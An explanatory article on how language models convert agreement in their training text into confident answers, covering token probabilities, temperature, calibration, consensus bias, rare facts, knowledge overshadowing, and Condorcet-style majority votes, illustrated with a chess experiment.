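# How language models turn agreement in their training text into confident answers, and where this fails

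## What does it mean for a language model to be confident?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now ask them factual questions they once looked up in an encyclopaedia. The models draw most of their answers from text that people wrote, in which some claims recur thousands of times in nearly the same words, while others appear once or in versions that contradict each other. A model tends to give a recurring claim a high probability and state it in an assured tone, often with good reason. But texts can also agree because their writers copied one another or made the same mistake, and the resulting answer may sound just as assured. Agreement in the text, the model's confidence and the truth of the claim are separate, and "confidence"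 alone has at least four meanings.

### From text to an answer

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words. In other languages the pieces are often smaller: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a German title of 12 words that comes to 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network calculates a score u for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

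p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example of continuing the phrase "so long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of four tokens. The score of 1.2 for "all" becomes a probability of 0.44, 0.9 for "the" becomes 0.33, 0.1 for "your" becomes 0.15, and −0.5 for "that" becomes 0.08.

The system then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about a third of the time. Before the softmax step, the system divides the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four tokens are almost equally probable. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a trained model gives "Charles" a high probability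 and, once "Charles" is in the text, does the same for "Darwin". No step in this loop checks the answer against anything outside the network unless developers connect the model to a search engine or another tool.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network is trained on a very large body of text, mostly web pages plus books and Wikipedia, to predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.82 when p is 0.44 and 2.53 when p is 0.08. The training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty. The target is always the next token in the document, whether or not the document is right, so how often a claim appears in the text influences the probability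 the network gives it.

A network that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar instruction, about the theory of gravity. Developers turn such a network into an assistant by post-training it. The first step is instruction tuning, in which the network trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. It again learns to predict tokens, but now only those in the response.

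The next stage of training uses ratings. People, or other models used in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable. Raters only choose between the two, so a preferred response can still be bad. In a pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a published dataset, the preferred answer to "What is malaria?" cites a health agency, and the rejected one is an admission of ignorance. In another pair, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred answer begins with an admission of ignorance and then makes a false claim about American food labels.

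Developers also use automatic rewards, where a program checks the response. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the final answer with the known one. Other programs check only the form of the response. One prompt contains a question about whether the government made up the moon landing, and an instruction to include one of three set phrases, for yes, no or maybe. The program accepts any of the three. Post-training can therefore change how readily a model answers, and in what manner, without adding evidence about the subject.

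### Four things called confidence

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, though Philadelphia is far better known. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Pennsylvania?" and gives Harrisburg a probability of 0.70, Philadelphia 0.25 and Pittsburgh 0.05. (These figures are invented, and we assume each name is a single token.) These three probabilities are the model's answer distribution for this question, and one meaning of "confidence" is the 0.70 it gives Harrisburg.

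When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step, so four tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.66. Long answers therefore score lower simply because they are long, and some researchers use an average per token instead. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists both among the measures in use, along with the probability of a single token. Wording also affects the score. A model asked for the capital of Pennsylvania might begin with "Harrisburg" or with "The capital is", and the probability is split between these openings even though neither implies any doubt about the city. Users want the total probability of every wording of the same answer, which researchers can usually only estimate.

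One way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to ask the same question many times and measure sample agreement, the share of replies that give the same answer. Asked for the capital of Pennsylvania with ordinary sampling, at temperature 1, the model would name Harrisburg in about seven replies out of ten. At temperature 0.5, each probability is in effect squared and rescaled, and the share rises to 0.88. Under greedy decoding, all ten replies name Harrisburg. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a figure for sample agreement means little without the setting that produced it. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out that consistent answers aren't necessarily true. A model that gave Philadelphia a probability of 0.95 would be very consistent, but wrong.

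Stated confidence is the model's answer when someone asks how sure it is. In the procedure of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model receives the question together with its own earlier answer and must choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). The model that gave Harrisburg a probability of 0.70 could well choose "Almost certain", because the choice is newly generated text with its own token probabilities, and nothing in the procedure forces them to match the earlier ones. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn how people express confidence and not how often those people are right. This claim is too strong if it means that stated confidence carries no information. The paper itself allows that a model's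 self-assessment can be informative on familiar kinds of question, though how informative it is has to be tested.

An answer can also be confident in tone, whether or not anyone asks about certainty. "Harrisburg is the capital" sounds more assured than "it is probably Harrisburg", which contains a hedge, a word or phrase that softens a statement (*Consistent but Miscalibrated*, 2026). Researchers score tone from the wording alone. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 that places "almost certain" above "very good chance". The scale also gives the top score to a reply that dodges the question, so a high score need not mean confidence in any answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) inserts each hedge into sentences that nobody could verify, so that a rater's knowledge of the subject doesn't affect the score.

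Some writers treat tone and stated confidence as the same thing because both are expressed in words. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, separate hedging from scores on a scale of 0 to 100 because people don't normally talk in such scores. They are also interested in hedges for a practical reason, which is that the companies that run models often hide the token scores, and repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Tone is the only one of the four signals that most users see.

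On the Pennsylvania question, the same model could thus assign its answer a probability of 0.70, repeat that answer every time under greedy decoding, write "almost certain" when asked for its confidence, and state the answer without a hedge. A model's wording can also understate its probability. If post-training rewarded caution, a model might write "I believe it may be Harrisburg" while assigning the name a probability of 0.99. Overconfidence does occur in practice, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports high stated confidence alongside widely spread token probabilities.

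Models can be trained so that their wording reflects how much their answers vary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) calls this property faithfulness and measures it by comparing how firmly each assertion is worded with how much the sampled answers agree. A faithful model can still be wrong, because if it mistakenly names Philadelphia every time, its wording is faithful when it says "Philadelphia is the capital" without hedging.

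### Calibration

Connecting confidence with truth requires counting correct answers. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Here are three imaginary models, each with 100 answers to the same questions.

| Model | Confidence given | Number of answers | Number correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
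| A | 90% | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| A | 60% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| B | 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| C | 72% | 100 | 72 | 72% |

All three models get 72 answers right. Model B is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Models A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but only A helps a user decide which answers to check, because C gives every answer the same confidence. A model can therefore be well calibrated even if its confidence scores are uninformative or its accuracy is low. For example, a model that gets 30 out of 100 answers right and assigns 30% confidence to all 100 is perfectly calibrated.

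The same test applies to each of the four kinds of confidence, and a model can pass it on one and fail it on another. Hedges have to be converted into numbers before they can be tested. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* takes its values from a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions between "impossible" and "definite". The word "overconfident" can also refer to either language or numbers. Jurafsky and Martin use it to describe very certain language in wrong answers, whereas in the table it means a gap between two percentages.

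Calibration is also a property of a group of answers, so it depends on which questions are in the group. If all 100 questions were like the Pennsylvania one, where a wrong answer is famous and the right one is obscure, the answers Model A gives with 90% confidence might be right only half the time, even though the model hasn't changed.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city, as Scientific American's *Hive Mind* explains. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this as one of its examples in proposing a way to improve on majority votes. Giving more weight to people who feel sure does not help, since people are often as confident in the wrong answer as in the right one. The majority are, in effect, all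 relying on the same reason, which would lead almost anyone who relied on it to the same mistake.

Four things are easy to confuse: how often a claim is written down, how many people believe it, how many independent grounds support it, and whether it is true. Each can vary without the others. If two hundred newspapers print one agency report, the claim appears in two hundred texts but rests on one reporter's work. Many people may believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania without ever writing it down, while reference works repeatedly list Harrisburg. The people who write are also not a representative sample of the people who hold views. Jurafsky and Martin note that people in the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of training text, which skews what models generate towards their perspectives. A model is trained only on the written record,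 which doesn't directly show how many people believe a claim, how many independent grounds support it, or whether it is true.

Grounds are the observations, measurements or arguments on which a claim rests. Two of them are independent to the extent that an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Suppose that a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and that any one witness gives the right answer 80% of the time. One witness who says yes makes the odds 4 to 1. Three who reached their answers separately make them 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two of the three merely copied the other, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80%. The written record looks the same in both cases, with three texts that say yes. (Most real sources fall somewhere in between, since a writer who borrows a claim may also have checked it.)

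Consensus bias is a tendency to favour the most often recorded view more than the evidence warrants. In the case of the copied witness, a model that put 98% on yes would be 18 points above the 80% that the evidence supports. Its answer may still be correct, since the bias is only in the excess confidence. A single answer can't establish the tendency, but a series of answers could if the model's confidence rose with the number of copies while the underlying evidence stayed the same.

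Favouring a well-supported consensus is not in itself a bias. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is among the most repeated in medicine, and it rests on studies of patients, long-term studies of smokers, and laboratory work on tobacco smoke, which are prone to quite different errors. The evidence therefore warrants a very high probability, and a model that split its probability evenly between the claim and its denial for the sake of balance would be less accurate. A wrong answer doesn't prove bias either, because good independent evidence sometimes points the wrong way, and a model that follows it will be wrong without having given the majority view too much weight.

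The word "warrants" makes the definition hard to apply, because somebody has to judge what the evidence supports, apart from how often people have repeated a claim. Anyone can check the capital of Pennsylvania in a reference work in a minute. On a disputed question in nutrition or history, specialists may disagree about which studies or documents are independent, and any estimate of a model's bias then depends on whose judgment is used.

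## How does a view that recurs in text become a confident answer?

Pretraining penalises a network by −log p for each token it predicts, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 100 training texts contain the words "The bridge opened in", followed by a year that is a single token. Forty continue with 1912, and the other sixty are split evenly among six other years. The network's average penalty for predicting the year is lowest when it gives each year a probability equal to its share of the texts, so 1912 gets 40%. In this example, a firm answer appears only later, when the system picks a token.

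### Why training reproduces the shares

Let f_i be the share of texts that continue with answer i, and p_i the probability the network gives that answer. The average penalty, or cross-entropy, is

−Σ_i f_i log p_i

and the probabilities have to sum to 1. The standard way to minimise a quantity under such a constraint is to add the constraint with a multiplier λ, and minimise

−Σ_i f_i log p_i + λ(Σ_i p_i − 1)

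At the minimum the derivative with respect to each p_i is zero, so −f_i/p_i + λ = 0, or p_i = f_i/λ. Since the shares and the probabilities both sum to 1, λ must be 1. Therefore

p_i = f_i

The penalty is convex, so this is the only minimum. An ideal learner therefore gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the training text in that context, which is called frequency matching.

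When the network's probabilities match the share of texts that give each year, the average penalty for the bridge is 1.75. If the network put 1912 at 0.70 and each rival at 0.05, the average would be 1.94, about the same as if it treated all seven years as equally likely (1.95). At 0.94 and 0.01, the average would rise to 2.79, because each of the sixty texts with other years would carry a large penalty. Pretraining therefore doesn't reward a network for exaggerating the leading view.

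The derivation assumes that all 100 texts share one context. But a network predicts each token from all the text before it, so if 1912 appeared mainly in local newspapers and the other years mainly in guidebooks, the network could use the style of the text as a cue. It would then get the lowest penalty by giving 1912 a high probability after newspaper text and a low one after guidebook text. A chatbot user's question may resemble neither, and the share of texts giving each year does not by itself determine how the network will respond.

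The network also needs enough capacity to store the shares for every context, and enough training to reach the minimum. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small networks on mathematics problems that had only correct solutions, so the matching probability of any wrong solution was zero. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with a list of possible wrong ones, a network with 86 million weights gave the correct one 99.7% of the probability. One with 3.5 million weights gave it only 64.1% and spread the rest over solutions it had never met in training. (Departures from matching can also favour the truth, as Krestnikov found for some networks trained on contradictory solutions.)

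Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect something similar from networks that fall well short of the ideal. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence, lowering the probability of its top answer on all those questions would reduce its penalty, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would help. They assume that training finds all the easy adjustments, and have only partial proofs of this. The argument also works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

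The tests covered models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration became unreliable after post-training, or when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

Matching the record still differs from being calibrated. A probability of 0.40 for 1912 is a good forecast of which date a text about the bridge will give. It is a good estimate of the truth only if, over many such questions, views that make up 40% of the record are right 40% of the time. Such views could be right nearly always if writers make scattered mistakes and only the correct answer recurs, but much less often if most of the writers who agree copied a single misprint.

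### How 40% becomes nearly always

Dividing the scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, because exp(u_i/T) equals exp(u_i) to the power 1/T:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The 0.40 for 1912 becomes 0.16, and each rival's 0.10 becomes 0.01, or 0.06 for all six together. After rescaling, 1912 has 0.16/0.22, about 73%, and each rival has less than 5%. At T = 0.25, 1912 has nearly 98%, while at T = 2 it has only 25%. Greedy decoding always gives 1912, since it is the most probable year.

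The outcome depends heavily on how the other sixty texts divide. In each row below, 1912 has 40% of the record.

| The other 60% | 1912 at T = 1 | 1912 at T = 0.5 | 1912 under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year with 60% | 40% | 31% | Never |
| Two years with 30% each | 40% | 47% | Always |
| Three years with 20% each | 40% | 57% | Always |
| Six years with 10% each | 40% | 73% | Always |

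Dissent can disappear from a model's replies because few people wrote it down. At T = 0.5, a single rival view with 10% of the record against 90% would appear in only about 1% of replies. In the bridge example, however, most texts give a year other than 1912, and their dissent disappears because it is split among several years. The next token has to be a particular year, so no single token represents the 60% of the record that contradicts 1912. Under greedy decoding, a view only has to be more common than its largest rival. Against six equal rivals, any share above one seventh of the record, about 14%, is enough.

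Someone who saw only the replies could not reconstruct the record. At T = 0.5, a record with 62% for 1912 and 38% for a single other year would also produce 1912 in 73% of replies. Comparing answers one-to-one is just as misleading. In the bridge example, 1912 appears four times as often as any other year, though only a minority of the texts give it. Krestnikov points out that researchers who compare a correct answer with one wrong answer at a time can therefore find a preference for truth in a model that merely matches frequencies. If the correct answer has half the record and two or more wrong answers share the other half, the correct one wins every comparison. In one set of networks, adding a second false rule raised the correct answer's success rate in such comparisons from 47% to 79%, while its share of the total probability stayed at 48%.

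The reply may also sound more certain than the evidence justifies. Most texts that date a bridge state the year without mentioning that other texts disagree. If all 100 texts do this, a network that imitates them states every year without qualification, even one it samples one time in ten. None of the texts mentions the disagreement, so the network has no sentence about it to imitate. A few articles that discussed the conflicting dates would supply such a sentence, but under frequency matching it would get only those articles' small share of the probability.

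### Wordings and copies

There are few ways to write a year, but many ways to word most claims. Suppose 40 of 100 texts say floods closed the bridge, all in the same words, and the other 60 say a ship hit it, in six wordings with ten texts each. If every wording begins with a different token, the same arithmetic applies as before, and greedy decoding always produces the flood explanation even though most of the texts say a ship hit the bridge.

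The total probability of a claim is

P(claim k) = Σ p(z), over every wording z that expresses k

Nakkiran and colleagues estimate this sum by sampling many replies at T = 1 and using a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. For the bridge, about 60% of the replies would name the ship. But at T = 0.5, which sharpens the distribution, the six wordings that name the ship would together make up 27% of replies, so counting replies would no longer recover the majority view.

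Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this splitting in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. Asked which North American nation has the most people, with the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it gives "Canada" the higher probability, because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A." They divided an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is", which removes much of the penalty for unusual wording. On a set of common-sense questions, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7%. But *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that splitting cannot change the winner of a multiple-choice question when the probability outside the listed options is smaller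 than the gap between the top two.

Splitting begins with the training penalty. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, object that next-token training treats "mother" as an error when the document has "mom". A network that divided its probability equally between the two words would incur a penalty of 0.69 each time, even though both refer to the same person. They propose training on groups of equivalent words instead.

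Yet a network also needs varied wording to learn a fact, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). Without enough variation, it may only memorise a string. A network uses the same weights in every context, so training on one wording can improve its predictions in another, including its answer to a question that no document contains. A claim that always appears in the same words therefore has an advantage where those words are likely to come next, but may have a disadvantage elsewhere.

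Copies change the shares more directly. Suppose that 31 of the forty texts with 1912 carry the same agency report, word for word. Developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training, which here would leave one copy of the report and the nine other texts with 1912. Its share would drop from 40 out of 100 to 10 out of 70, the same as each of its rivals. But if the newspapers had reworded the report, a program that searches only for identical passages would keep all 31 versions, and 1912 would still have 40%.

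### Facts with few documents

A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. If nothing contradicts it, it makes up 100% of the record in its context, so an ideal learner that matches frequencies would be certain of it. Actual models have far more trouble with rare facts than with common ones, so they do not meet the conditions of the derivation when the facts are rare.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy varies with how often a fact appears in its training text, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The long tail is the many facts that each appear in few documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over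 55% on those with about 10,000. The counts were rough. Of 300 documents they checked by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

This correlation doesn't seem to arise because rare questions are harder, since Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test for causation, they trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, where the first model had already done badly.

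The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, so part of the drop may come from shorter training. The result supports a causal role for the documents, but it compares many documents with none, so it doesn't show how much each additional document contributes. The counts also left out documents with wrong answers, so they measure how often the correct answer appears, but not how common it is relative to wrong ones.

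Larger models have since given different results. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original article up to the answer, and counted a fact as encoded if the model usually completed it correctly. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts. The researchers then asked ordinary questions about the same facts, in different phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at a certain club, and where that band first played).

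Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. The gap in recall was much wider. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model could answer the questions for 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

These results fit the condition about context. A rare fact may be the most probable continuation after the opening of its own article but not after a bare question. The results are also correlational, since page visits stand in for frequency in the training text, and facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent to begin with. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that failures on rare, specialist and cultural knowledge persist even though larger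 models do better on average.

### Popular facts that displace rarer ones

A model can also get a fact wrong because the fact resembles a more common one. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes such mistakes to knowledge overshadowing, in which the model gives too little weight to the word that distinguishes a rare case from a popular one. For example, "Happy New" should be followed by "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" by "Day". If "Happy New Year" is far more common and "Groundhog" has too little influence on the prediction, the model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" as well.

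A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would not make this mistake, because the two phrases are different contexts and each has only one continuation. Overshadowing occurs when the network partly merges them. If the distinguishing word had no effect and the popular phrase were ten times as frequent, the popular continuation would get 10/11 of the probability, about 91%, after either phrase. The model would give false answers even if every sentence in its training text were true.

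To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. Each pair of sequences shared most of its tokens and differed in a distinguishing part and in the final answer. The researchers varied the ratio P of popular to rare examples from 2:1 to 100:1. They then measured R, which is how often the network gave the popular answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gave that answer to the popular prompt, where it was correct. The results followed

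R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. On this formula, going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much to the relative error rate as going from 10:1 to 50:1. (The line has to flatten eventually, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.) Since the researchers set the ratios themselves, this is causal evidence for the effect of relative frequency, at least for artificial sequences. Formulas fitted to these networks also predicted the error rates of models that they trained further on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8.0%.

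Errors also increased when the shared part was longer relative to the distinguishing part. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of being alive for a cat that was already dead when it was put in Schrödinger's box. When the description of the box was longer but still said the cat was dead, the model answered 50%, the usual figure for a cat that starts out alive. This is a single case, and GPT-4o's training text is not public, so nobody can check the frequencies behind the answer.

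Overshadowing differs from the long-tail problem because it depends on relative frequency, so a fact that appears in 10,000 documents can still be overshadowed by a similar one that appears in a million. It also became worse with size in these experiments, which used models of up to 13 billion weights. Calderon and colleagues found gains from size, but they measured something different. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the proportion of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, and a growing fraction of the remaining errors were failures to recall encoded facts. The two findings are compatible because a larger model can store more facts and still produce the wrong one when two are similar.

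### Changing the frequency on purpose

Researchers can rarely say how often a real fact appears in the training text. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that this is hard to estimate even with full access to the data, so it uses invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) also used invented facts to test whether frequency in the training text can sway a model when the prompt already contains what it needs to answer correctly.

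Tong and colleagues start with a prompt that describes someone associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars, and asks whether this is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Both recorded for Warner, but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that Warner may appear with Clapton more often in the training text, which would lead the model towards him even though the detail is true of both men.

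The experiment used 50 pairs of invented people, with 40 training sentences about each person. Some of these sentences linked the person to one of two institutions, B and F. In each pair, the person who would be the right answer in the later test had a rare link to B and a more frequent one to F. The person who would be the wrong answer had a frequent link to B and a rare one to F. At the lowest dose the two links were equally common, each appearing in 2 of a person's 40 sentences. At the highest dose the frequent link appeared in 28 sentences, the rare one still appeared in 2, and the rest were neutral.

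The test prompt gave short biographies of both people. It linked both to the same institution, so the answer depended on other facts in the biographies. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the wrong person by subtracting the right name's average log-probability per token from the wrong name's. They did this once with B as the shared institution and once with F, then subtracted the F result from the B result. If training frequency had no influence, this difference would be close to zero at every dose.

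They used three instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion weights each, and three random seeds per model. These are the averages:

| Model | Lowest dose | Middle dose | Highest dose | Slope across five doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

All nine slopes, one for each combination of model and seed, were positive, but they varied widely. For Ministral at the highest dose, changing the shared institution from F to B multiplied the ratio of the wrong name's per-token probability to the right name's by about 1.76 (e^0.564). For Llama the factor was only 1.07.

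Tong and colleagues started from the same model for each dose and changed only the mix of sentences, so the experiment shows that frequency caused the shift. It doesn't show that a model's probability for an answer equals that answer's share of the training text, because the sentences linked people to institutions rather than giving competing answers to one question. The scores also measure preference, which can shift without changing the model's answer.

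In a separate test, Tong and colleagues took 91 questions about real scientists that a Llama model with 8 billion weights had answered wrongly, and blanked out the phrase in each that most favoured the wrong person. The share of correct answers in repeated sampling rose from 37.9% to 52.4%, while blanking out a random phrase of the same length left it at 38.0%. A phrase strongly associated with a name can therefore change which name the model gives. But the researchers had not controlled how often these phrases appeared in the training text, so the test cannot show where the associations came from.

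The dose experiment also retrained only the last four blocks of layers in already trained models, using 4,000 sentences built from a handful of templates. It doesn't show how large the effect is when a network learns from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, where a frequent link usually comes with many other facts about the same person.

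## When does agreement make a model more accurate than its sources?

Suppose three people each answer 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to 64.8%. With five people the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. A language model that matches the frequencies in its training text and answers by greedy decoding works much like a majority vote. It can therefore be more accurate than any of its sources, but this depends on how their mistakes are distributed.

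### What a majority vote needs

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. If each of n voters (with n odd) is right with probability p, then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If the voters are independent and p is the same for all of them and above one half, this probability rises with n and approaches 100%. If p is below one half, a vote makes things worse. Three people who are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and five only 31.7%.

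The voters also need to be about equally accurate. If one person is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so asking the first person alone would be better.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who have never met can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same misleading evidence or learned the same method. Suppose the evidence is good on three quarters of the questions, where each person is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30% of the time. Each person is right 60% of the time overall, but as the group grows, the majority gets nearly all the first kind right and nearly all the second kind wrong, so its accuracy approaches 75% instead of 100%. The effect is slight in small groups.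 A majority of five is right 66.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% if mistakes were independent. The large-group result is the relevant one for a claim that appears in thousands of documents.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. *Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's theorem to votes where the most popular of several options wins, and shows that each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If each voter has a 30% chance of choosing the correct answer and a 10% chance of choosing each of seven wrong ones, a large enough group will almost certainly pick the correct answer.

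### A model as a vote over its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, applied this reasoning to models that learn by imitation. They use "transcendence" for cases where a model scores higher than the best of the sources that produced its training data. (They call these sources experts, however unskilled.) In their theory, k sources answer questions, and source i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). Every source is equally likely to have answered any given question. A learner with unlimited data, and the capacity to fit any pattern, ends up with the average of the sources:

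f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x)

If the model samples from this average at temperature 1, its expected score is the average of the sources' scores, which can't exceed the best source's score. Imitation alone therefore never produces transcendence under these assumptions. Lowering the temperature can, because it moves probability towards the answer with the most support. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it does so with greedy decoding.

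They then prove that greedy decoding succeeds in two simple cases. The first has only one source, who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. With ten options, a source who picks at random half the time is right 55% of the time and gives each wrong answer 5% of the time. A model that copied these percentages would be right 55% of the time at temperature 1, but always right under greedy decoding, because the mistakes are spread over nine different wrong answers.

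In the second case, each source knows one subject and guesses in all the others. Suppose there are three subjects of equal size, three sources and ten options per question. On any question, one source gives the right answer and the other two spread their guesses evenly over the ten options. The model therefore gives the right answer a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%, and each wrong answer less than 7%. Each source is right 40% of the time across the three subjects, while greedy decoding is right every time, because the uninformed sources' guesses are too spread out to outweigh the right answer. If both uninformed sources had learned the same wrong answer, that answer would have had two thirds of the probability.

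### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill directly. They trained networks with 50 million weights on public games from the website Lichess to predict the text of a game, one character at a time. They gave the networks no board, rules or player ratings. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

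At a temperature of 0.001, which is close to greedy decoding, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1500, so the 1000 network was rated several hundred points above every player it had learned from. At temperature 1 this advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at an important moment. If different players make different mistakes, most of them still choose sensible moves in any one position, and a low temperature makes the network more likely to choose those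 moves.

The 1500 network did not outperform its sources. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, which they measured by how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500. They argue that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 isn't just random mistakes. Stronger players may lose because of gaps in understanding that they all share, which a vote can't correct.

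This explanation fits the theory, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on three datasets that differ in skill as well as diversity, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The first two networks also reached about the same rating, which could equally reflect a limit on how well a network of this size can play from a list of moves. Varying diversity while holding skill constant would help separate these explanations.

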